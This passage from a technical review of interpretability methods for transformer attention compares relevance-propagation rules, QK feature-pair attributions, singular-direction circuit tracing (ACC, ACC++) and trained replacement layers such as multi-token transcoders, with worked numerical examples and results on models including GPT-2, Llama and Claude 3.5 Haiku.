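| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
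| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP performs best on BERT and Llama, but not on GPT-2. The best method there was ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention weights as constants and scored 0.867 and 0.885 on the two models. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, given that the architectures share most of their components. Results on one family of models therefore don't reliably predict which rule will suit another.

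### Scores that depend on grouping

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with the equal split that doesn't involve the softmax. A program gets 24 from 2 × 3 × 4 whether it multiplies the first two numbers first or the last two. But if each multiplication splits its credit equally between its two inputs, the grouping changes how much credit each number gets.

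| Grouping | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 | Credit to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first grouping, 4 gets half of the 24, and 2 and 3 share the rest. AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance, which means it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

You et al. confirmed this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. It used attention without a softmax, so it could multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The two versions shared their weights and gave the same answers, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the problem affects real language models.

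AttnLRP's general rule for a product of several factors avoids the problem in the numerical example. Applied to all three factors at once, it gives each a relevance of 8. You et al. suggest something similar for attention, propagating relevance through a larger block in one step, but leave the details to future work.

### Leave-one-out and deletion tests

You and colleagues also compared both rules with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when one token is missing. They used BERT-base models trained to classify the sentiment of SST sentences and IMDB reviews. The correlation column shows the agreement with leave-one-out, where 1 is perfect. The deletion column shows the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, as in the LLaMA 2 tests.

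| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two rules agree with it about equally on IMDB. In the deletion test, AttnLRP does better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB. Achtibat and colleagues had found the opposite on IMDB with LLaMA 2, so the model and the details of the test matter as well as the data.

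You et al. then switched off credit through the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching it off in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than switching it off in all 12. Switching it off in layer 10 alone raised the correlation to 0.32. They concluded that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers.

The IMDB results only partly support this. Switching off the softmax route in the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Switching it off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but improved the deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67. On SST, the change in layers 7 to 12 that greatly raised the correlation also lowered the deletion score from 0.83 to 0.77.

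The SST deletion scores are also too unstable to settle the ranking. Keeping the softmax route only in the first layer gave 0.98, compared with 0.79 for CP-LRP. This single-layer change moved the score by 0.19, nearly five times the gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

The comparison doesn't isolate the softmax rule either, because CP-LRP differs from AttnLRP in two ways. It sends no credit through the softmax, and it gives the values all of the credit instead of half. AttnLRP's halving accumulates over layers, so a route through the values of three successive heads keeps only an eighth of the credit that CP-LRP would give it, while a route along the residual stream loses none. A variant that discards the weights' half without giving it to the values would separate the two effects.

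### Why the tests disagree

Leave-one-out removes one token and keeps the rest, so it misses words that can stand in for each other. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "moving", that either word alone is enough to add 5 to the logit for a positive review, and that "film" adds 0.3. Removing either "superb" or "moving" leaves the logit unchanged because the other word is still there, so the leave-one-out scores are 0 for "superb", 0 for "moving" and 0.3 for "film".

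A method that gave the words scores of 2.5, 2.5 and 0.3 would have a correlation of −1 with those leave-one-out scores. It would still do well on the deletion test, because removing the two highest-scoring words first sharply lowers the logit. Deleting words in leave-one-out order would remove "film" first and barely lower the logit.

This probably explains part of the leave-one-out method's poor deletion score on IMDB, where long reviews have more room for repetition. In addition, You and colleagues removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 for the deletion test but one at a time for the correlation, so the two columns come from different edits. The correlation also depends on the size of every token's score, whereas deletion depends only on the order of the scores.

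Products create a further mismatch. In the 2 × 3 × 4 example, setting any factor to zero removes the whole output, so each factor's leave-one-out score is 24. These scores sum to 72, while relevance scores have to sum to 24. Attention contains many products, and no method that conserves relevance can reproduce the leave-one-out scores for a product.

Both tests also give the model texts with missing pieces, which it may handle in unusual ways. The grammar test avoids that problem but assumes that the model relies on the subject, when it may have picked up the grammatical number from another word. These tests measure credit to input tokens, so they don't directly check whether a particular query or key received the right amount. Activation patching can check that.

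The study by You and colleagues has three main limits, which they acknowledge. It uses one BERT architecture, a toy attention network, and removal by masking. The results are a good reason to distrust the softmax rule in BERT on short sentences, but they don't justify ignoring queries and keys in general, since AttnLRP mostly did better on the larger models in the earlier tests.

### Newer rules

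Relevance rules can also lose credit that belongs to token positions. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing relevance rules for transformers ignore how the model encodes token order, and that this breaks conservation. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, the rotation affects a head only through its attention weights, so CP-LRP can't give it any credit.

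*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the version of AttnLRP based on inputs and gradients to transformers that forecast time series. It averages the magnitudes of the scores over many samples to estimate which variables influence which.

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) adapt the same rules to basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. With rules for 47 operations, their software handled 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 architectures without model-specific code. This makes relevance propagation much easier to apply to a new design. However, the scores also depend closely on how a programmer wrote the model, so changing the order of multiplication could change the attribution without changing the output.

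## Breaking attention scores into pairs of features

Gradients and relevance rules give a query or a key a single number, so they can't show which properties of two positions made a head connect them. We can look for those properties by breaking the attention score into pairs of features. Attribution graphs usually omit this step. Mazur and colleagues, for instance, leave it to future work as a separate and harder problem.

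### One term for each pair

The score s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x_i for a fixed x_j and linear in x_j for a fixed x_i. An SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of active features, a constant bias vector β and an error ε, which is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce:

x_i = Σ_a z_a d_a + β + ε_i

If we do the same for x_j and multiply out, every part of the query side meets every part of the key side once:

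s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b T_ab + terms that involve a bias or an error

Here T_ab is an entry of the QK table described earlier, a fixed number for each pair of features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls the list of terms QK attributions. The terms add up exactly to the score, provided the list includes the biases and errors.

Suppose two features are active at the destination, with activations 2 and 1, and two at the source, with activations 3 and 1. The pair weights T_ab are 0.5, 0, −0.2 and 0.4, and there is no bias or error.

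| | Key feature 1 (activation 3) | Key feature 2 (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

The score is 3.0 + 0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.8, and nearly all of it comes from one pair.

These numbers are contributions from pairs of features, so they don't directly give the contribution of each single feature. Removing query feature 1 lowers the score by 3.0, and removing key feature 1 lowers it by 2.4. The effects of removing each of the four features separately sum to 5.6, twice the score, because each pair is counted once for its query feature and once for its key feature. Ranking single features therefore requires a convention for dividing each pair's contribution, such as AttnLRP's equal split.

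As with the QK table, normalisation and position-dependent rotation complicate the calculation. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation. They describe the method for attention without rotation and expect it to extend to the common variants.

### Head loadings and the number of paths

Most of a model's heads have nothing to do with a given answer, so you need to know which heads carried the information before asking why a head attended somewhere. You can't identify these heads from an edge in an attribution graph, because the edge sums over every route between two features.

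The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives 13 choices per layer in GPT-2. Five layers give 371,293 combinations and eleven give about 1.8 trillion, not counting the positions where the information might stop on the way. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, since long edges still run through chains of heads.

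Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by placing features at every layer. Each edge then connects neighbouring layers and can pass through only one head, although several heads in that layer may share it. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the part of the edge that runs through attention is

Σ_h a_ij^h z_s z_t (d_t · W_OV^h d_s)

where h runs over the heads in the layer. Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributed to the edge. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2 and both heads in a layer have an OV product of 0.5, but one attends to the source with weight 0.9 and the other with weight 0.02. Their loadings are 2.7 and 0.06, so we would look at the QK attributions of the first head and ignore the other. The rest of the edge comes from the residual stream and the feed-forward layer.

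Kamath and colleagues put features at every layer by training SAEs on the residual stream. They also tried replacing the attention layers with sparse networks and training SAEs on the attention layers' outputs, but chose the residual stream because reconstruction errors in both alternatives accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

This choice gives up the linear treatment of feed-forward layers that transcoders allow, because the strength of an edge through such a layer now comes from a gradient computed on the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or may apply only to that prompt.

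An edge can also be spread over many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a model trained to use few attention connections. Accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads on average in the sparse model, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Computing a graph for the sparse model took minutes instead of hours because most connections were known to be exactly zero.

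### Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues returned to the prompts that frozen graphs had failed to explain. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. These heads' QK attributions suggested two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, they chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their keys. The values stayed the same, so "Sally" was still available to copy. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. (Steering so many heads was necessary partly because later heads compensate for earlier ones.)

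An earlier step has to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. In textbook descriptions of induction, a head that always attends to the previous token does this. In Haiku, the relevant heads' attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. These features explain why the heads attend from "Sally" to a title, but not how they would attend to the nearest one if the text contained several. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

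A variant of the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", after an earlier mention of "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model answers "Sue". Here "Mary" features in the query matched "token after Mary" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other, but the cross terms were weak. If the head had matched only one query direction with one key direction, both query features and both key features would have to lie along those directions, and the cross terms would be large too. The head must therefore have used at least two separate matches. Kamath and colleagues saw several others, including a general preference for names, which came from the query-side bias.

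They also looked at how the model completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it produced near-synonyms of "petit" instead. Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect.

### Multiple choice

For the question about the end of World War II, the frozen graph couldn't show how the model found option B. The loadings identified a fairly small group of heads. The main key-side features in these heads' scores were "correct answer" features on the tokens of the 1945 option, which interacted with the query-side bias and with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt asks for a choice.

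Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens. In further tests, they also added it to the tokens of option A or C. Moving the feature changed which option the model chose, as the explanation predicted. This is stronger evidence than the tests of the original graphs, which held attention patterns fixed.

The graph shows less clearly how the model recognises 1945 as correct. Features for the year appear to combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the connections between those positions.

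### Heads that check whether a statement is right

When prompted for a yes or no, Haiku answers yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling the colour of a banana and comparing it with the colour in the question.

In the "yellow" prompt, the answer depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the "red" prompt on a feature for discordant statements. Both features received their input from the "banana" token. The features on that token differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. However, different heads carried the information in each prompt. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and discordance heads did so when they didn't.

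The QK attributions showed why. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. In the exact split, most of the difference between the answers came from the attention weights. A frozen graph would show "banana" leading to "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other, but would not show why the answer changed.

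In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "no". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. It took stronger steering to turn a "no" into a "yes" through concordance heads than to turn a "yes" into a "no" through discordance heads, perhaps because several checks have to succeed before the model accepts a statement.

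The same heads also responded to arithmetic. With "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" in the sum, and the signs were again opposite in the two kinds of head. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed the signs. It is unclear how many kinds of error these heads can detect.

### The number of pairs

Liu and Deng write the score as a double sum over the whole dictionary, so doubling the number of features quadruples the number of possible pairs. Only active features contribute on a given prompt, but if 100 are active at each position, one score still has 10,000 feature pairs. A head computes about half a million scores on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so a single head has about five billion terms.

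Sorting the terms by size helps when a few dominate. If thousands of small terms add up to most of the score, the largest terms explain little, and their feature labels can make them look more informative than they are. Large error terms cause a similar problem because they have no labels.

Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to shorten the list of feature pairs during training. They learned separate features for queries and keys, along with a mask that switches off most of the pairs. They reasoned that most query features are irrelevant to most key features, and that the small interactions between them are noise with little effect on the attention pattern.

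Another option is to compare a pair's interaction with those of random pairs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a setting where Haiku often gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that it could normally answer. Its features still marked the right option in about 93% of cases, but a negative interaction between two other features lowered attention to that option. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs in the same head. Error terms also played some part, which the researchers could not fully characterise.

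### Why a score doesn't explain a weight

Suppose the head in the worked example can also attend to a second position, where key feature 1 again has activation 3 but key feature 2 is absent. The score there is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4, compared with 2.8 at the original position, so the attention weights are 0.40 at the second position and 0.60 at the original. The head attends more to the original position entirely because of the pair worth 0.4, which is missing at the second. The 3.0 term is the largest, but it doesn't contribute to the difference because it is the same at both positions.

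Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method can list the terms for every position, including negative ones, but someone still has to compare the lists by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could use competition to set priorities, attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B. It would only need to give A a higher score than B. Anyone who studied one connection at a time would miss this rule, because they would see only separate reasons to attend to A and to B.

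One remedy is to explain a difference in scores. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, do this in a method called ACC, for attention-causal communication. It uses relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other m − 1 positions:

r_j = s_j − (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{n≠j} s_n

Relative attention is still linear in the scores, so it splits into the same kinds of terms. Any term that adds the same amount to every position cancels. In the example, the misleading 3.0 cancels, and the relative attention of the first position is 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4. Relative attention is positive whenever a position receives more than an equal share of attention.

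The converse doesn't hold. If a position has score 3 and two others have score 0, its relative attention is 3 and its weight is 0.91. If the others have scores 5 and −5, its relative attention is still 3, but its weight is only 0.12, because the softmax gives the most weight to the highest score, whatever the average is.

### ACC: directions instead of features

ACC also avoids feature dictionaries. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

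W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each part has a query direction u_k, a key direction v_k and a strength σ_k. Before division by √d_head, the score is the sum of the terms σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j). Each query direction interacts only with the key direction that has the same index k, so the score in a GPT-2 head has at most 64 terms instead of millions of possible pairs.

This is useful when a small share of the 64 terms accounts for most of the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) tested GPT-2 on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Typically 20 or fewer terms accounted for a head's score, and often just two or three did.

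Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer an explanation for why singular directions match features. If a head should give a high score only when one feature is in the query and another is in the key, training pushes W_QK to connect those two directions and little else, which makes them a matching pair of singular directions. They confirmed this in a small model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions. In the real heads they examined, one to four terms were usually enough to account for relative attention. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions but kept their strengths, so it can't be due just to a few directions being very strong. However, they couldn't observe the true features of the real models, and when a head uses more features than it has dimensions, some features have to share a direction.

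Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* describes how ACC uses these terms. ACC first finds the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to the relative attention. It then finds the smallest set of earlier heads and layers whose outputs along those directions add up to the same total. ACC repeats these steps for the heads it finds, which produces a circuit from a single run of the model, without patching.

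### ACC++: measuring the actual attention weight

The successor, ACC++, drops relative attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the linear stand-in had added spurious components to the circuits. ACC++ works on the attention weight itself, in three steps.

1. Treat each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate, and record the amount c_n that it adds to the score of each position n.
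2. Estimate how much each candidate contributed to the weight on the chosen position j, using integrated gradients. This technique scales all the scores up together from zero to their actual values and accumulates the gradient on the way.
3. Remove the highest-ranked candidates one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight drops below a threshold.

If a_n(t) is the weight on position n when every score is multiplied by t, the credit in step 2 is

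credit = ∫₀¹ a_j(t) (c_j − Σ_n a_n(t) c_n) dt

The bracket compares what a candidate adds at j with what it adds on average, so a candidate that changes every score equally gets no credit. The same formula applies to the feature pairs in the worked example, where the weight on the first position rises from 0.50, when both scores are zero, to 0.60. The pair contributing 0.4 gets credit for all of that 0.10 increase, and the pairs contributing 3.0 and −0.6 get none.

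Accumulating the gradient along the whole path also avoids the saturation that makes attribution patching fail. In the earlier example with a score gap of 8, the credits sum to 0.50, which is the full rise in the attention weight from an equal share of 0.5 to almost 1.

The resulting circuits were much smaller. The table shows the average number of edges for the task with two names.

| Model | ACC | ACC++ |
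|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |

In the smaller circuits, removing the selected candidates still brought the attention weight below the threshold, as the method requires. These circuits overlapped with those other researchers had found by patching about as much as ACC's circuits did, and changing the selected signals affected the models' answers more than changing random signals. The threshold is a rule of thumb, set between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share of attention, and lowering it produces larger circuits.

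Singular directions have no labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the text on which each signal was strongest. They then tested whether a judge model matched the description to such text more often than to random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The method can also trace a signal that attracted attention back to the feed-forward layer that wrote it, but it can't identify what caused that layer to write it.

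### Contrastive covariance

If we already suspect that a head matches on a particular property, we can look for that property directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this without a feature dictionary. They collect many queries, and for each one a key k⁺ that matches it on the property and a key k⁻ that doesn't. Ideally, everything else about the two keys is the same. They then compute

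ΔC = E[q (k⁺)ᵀ] − E[q (k⁻)ᵀ]

where E is an average over the examples. Suppose queries and keys each have one coordinate for colour and one for size, with values of 1 or −1. When the colours match, the product of the colour coordinates is always 1, and when they differ, it is always −1, so the difference between the averages is 2. The size coordinates have the same average product in both cases, so they cancel. The singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that carry the property in the queries and in the keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it takes up.

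Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In heads that pick out the members of a category from a list, each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up a single dimension. Other prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Some heads found the box partly from its place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and partly from the object's identity, which took up nine or ten.

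To check these directions, they exchanged the relevant part of the keys between the right box and a wrong one. Exchanging either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the keys along random directions had almost no effect. In the category task, the exchange didn't move all the attention, so the heads must also have used something else.

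The method can also divide up an attention score. Lee and colleagues split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and multiplied each by the key. The three results add up to the score, and the remainder's result is the amount left unexplained. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part another, a disagreement that could easily have been missed by looking only at the final attention weights. If the order and identity directions overlap, though, the results depend on which part is removed from the query first.

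The main limitation is that researchers have to know which property to look for. They define it by choosing matching and non-matching keys, and the model may not treat that property as a unit. When Lee and colleagues trained small heads with too few dimensions for all the properties the heads needed, the properties shared directions and the method no longer recovered their true sizes.

### Explanations that hold for one example

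A correct breakdown of one attention score may not apply to the next prompt. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuit for the two-name task depends on the order of the names. If the right answer is the second name, several heads label it as the second item in a pair, and a later head attends to it because of that label. If the right answer is the first name, the same later head relies on different signals, so a trace of one sentence would describe that head accurately but incompletely.

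Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads, partly to check for such differences. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps with years. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, QK attributions paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they put each year into the same sentence in turn, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown this cutoff.

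The same head also connects the parts of long words and links each line break to an earlier one. Previous work had studied this head only for its role in measuring line width.

In another case, the explanation was too narrow. None of the examples that most strongly activated one multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head also copied labels in sentiment tasks and helped track the speakers in a dialogue. Its key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark content as relevant, although these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues suspect that these are all examples of one general behaviour, but don't yet have a description of it precise enough to test.

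They did have a testable guess about a head that connects places and people. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all five were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's matrices create this difference. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head computes queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for other cities.

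The head's behavior was harder to explain on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The strongest pair in the QK attributions was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as expected if the head responds to a mismatch between countries. However, replacing it with each of the 51 other African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27, so a mismatch can't fully explain the original 0.87. Many of the head's other strong examples didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

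## Training interpretable replacements for attention layers

Breaking attention scores into feature pairs explains a head one prompt at a time but doesn't replace it. For feed-forward layers, a transcoder replaces the whole layer with units that are easier to understand. Several teams have tried to build a similar replacement for attention layers, ideally with units that show both why a head attends to a position and what it copies from there.

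### Why transcoders don't carry over

A transcoder has the same structure as the layer it replaces but with more units, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. An attention head's score is instead a bilinear form, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Lee and colleagues note that the rank of this form can be as high as the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2. The OV circuit can have the same rank.

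The simplest possible replacement heads have single numbers as their queries, keys and values, but they are too limited to replace an induction head, which has to find a different match for each of thousands of tokens. With single numbers, the score is the query times the key. If three source positions have keys 1, 2 and 3, a positive query always gives the third position the highest score, a negative query always gives it to the first, and no query gives it to the second. In two dimensions, we could space the keys evenly around a circle, so that every key is the best match for some query. But the margin between the best match and its neighbours shrinks quickly as keys are added. If all vectors have length 1, the best match scores 1.0, while its neighbours score 0.71 with eight keys and 0.998 with a hundred.

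A sum of many one-dimensional heads doesn't recreate a large head, because each one-dimensional head has its own softmax. Luger and colleagues suspect that such sums can't approximate every real head well, so a faithful replacement would need some units of higher rank.

Heads may also be the wrong units to start from. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attention superposition hypothesis, that one behaviour involves several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours. The paper cites a toy model in which five known behaviours share two heads.

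A head can do several unrelated jobs without being an example of superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write each job's result in a different direction, so later layers can distinguish the results using that head's output alone. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to both cats and cars, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two.

The main designs differ in where they get their attention weights:

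| Design | Source of the attention weights | What it learns to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | the original model | the layer's output, given that output |
| Multi-token transcoder | mixtures of the original model's patterns | the layer's output, given its input |
| Attention replacement layer | learned | the layer's output, given its input |
| QK diagonalisation | learned | the attention pattern |
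| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | learned, and shared by groups of heads | the layer's output, given its input |

### SAEs on attention outputs

The easiest option is to train an SAE on the attention layer's output. If r is a feature's encoder vector, the earlier formula a_ij (r · W_OV x_j) gives how much each head and source position adds to the feature's activation before the threshold is applied. The formula takes the attention weights as given, so the SAE can't explain them.

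In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found these features broadly interpretable. They added the features to attribution graphs, which then showed the layer and position of each attention step. This helped less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

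He and colleagues found that most of the features in their attention SAEs never activated. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this to the low rank of attention outputs. A feature initialized in a direction that the outputs rarely take has little to reconstruct, so the paper initializes each new unit inside the subspace that an original attention head uses.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a replacement for attention layers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The replacement predicts a layer's output from the separate outputs of its heads. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to one head and is easy to trace. But the encoders take as input what the heads produce after averaging, so this design can't explain the attention pattern either.

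### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder starts from the layer's input and includes the movement between positions. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes the activation z_j of each feature at every source position j.
2. The feature moves to the destination through its own mixture of the model's attention patterns. A learned number ℓ_h, the head loading, sets how much the feature uses head h.
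3. A decoder vector writes the result at the destination.

The activation that arrives at position i is

Σ_h ℓ_h Σ_j a_ij^h z_j

The loadings can be negative. Suppose one head has weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) on three positions and another has (0, 0.4, 0.6). With loadings of 1 and −1, the mixture is (0.6, 0, −0.6). Both heads attend to the second position, but their contributions from it cancel. If the feature has activations 2, 5 and 0 at the three positions, 1.2 arrives at the destination, all from the first position.

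Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings. The transcoder could also use an identity pattern, which leaves a feature where it is. When the researchers trained the transcoder to predict the residual stream after the whole layer, many features used only that pattern and so behaved like ordinary feed-forward features.

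To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. They treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, several heads might share a behaviour that is already clear in each of them, and a one-head limit would require more active features in that case too.

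In another experiment, they looked for structure that spans layers by training SAEs on the heads' value vectors in layer 4, in layer 10, and in both layers together. For the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. They read this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers. However, value vectors contain no attention weights. If both layers read the same feature from the residual stream, a joint SAE can represent it with one active feature instead of two, even if the layers use it for different purposes. The smaller number of active features is therefore more direct evidence of shared content than of shared attention behaviour.

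Learning jointly what moves and where it moves also seems to matter. Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder purely as an SAE, then trained a decoder to move its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of either multi-token transcoder. Reconstruction was comparable to or substantially worse than that of the one-head version, except when very few features were active.

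They had also expected that behaviours might fall into two groups, with some moving a single direction and others, such as copying, moving many. They grouped features with similar head loadings, since these share a pattern and differ only in what they move. The group sizes varied smoothly instead of forming two clusters.

A multi-token transcoder can show which attention heads move a feature and where they move it. It still uses the original model's attention patterns, so another method is needed to explain why the heads attend where they do.

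### Attention replacement layers

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to solve the whole problem at once. They trained a wide attention layer, with many more heads than the original, to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Each head was supposed to become one understandable unit, so they penalised complicated heads. The penalty for each head was

(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

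Here ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to grow with rank. Taking β = 0.75 and setting every nonzero singular value to 1 shows why β has to lie in this range.

| Behaviour | Cost as one head | Cost as rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|
| four independent skip-trigrams | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 heads × 1 = 4 |
| induction with four QK and four OV dimensions | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 16 heads × 1 = 16 |

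A skip-trigram is a rule such as "keep … in" → "mind". Each rule needs only one QK dimension and one OV dimension, so splitting the four rules into separate heads gives a lower penalty. Induction can copy any content after any match, so rank-one heads would have to cover all 16 combinations, and a single head gives a lower penalty. The skip-trigrams would stay in one head if β were below ½, and induction would split into separate heads if β were above 1.

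The trained layers contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this more to training difficulties than to the idea, and they moved on to narrower experiments.

### QK diagonalisation

One of those experiments, QK diagonalisation, dealt only with the attention pattern. It passes a head's queries through one encoder and its keys through another, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature with the same index. The products of these pairs add up to a score, and a softmax turns the scores into a pattern. Training compares this pattern with the original and penalises the number of active features.

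This avoids the millions of possible pairs that QK attributions have to cover. To be useful, it must also use far fewer active features than the head has dimensions, because the singular value decomposition already reproduces any score exactly with d_head terms.

With rank-one features, Jermyn and colleagues couldn't find a setup that brought the normalised error down to about 0.25 with a reasonably small number of active features. In almost every variant, nearly all the contribution came from around a thousand induction features. Adding more features didn't reduce the error.

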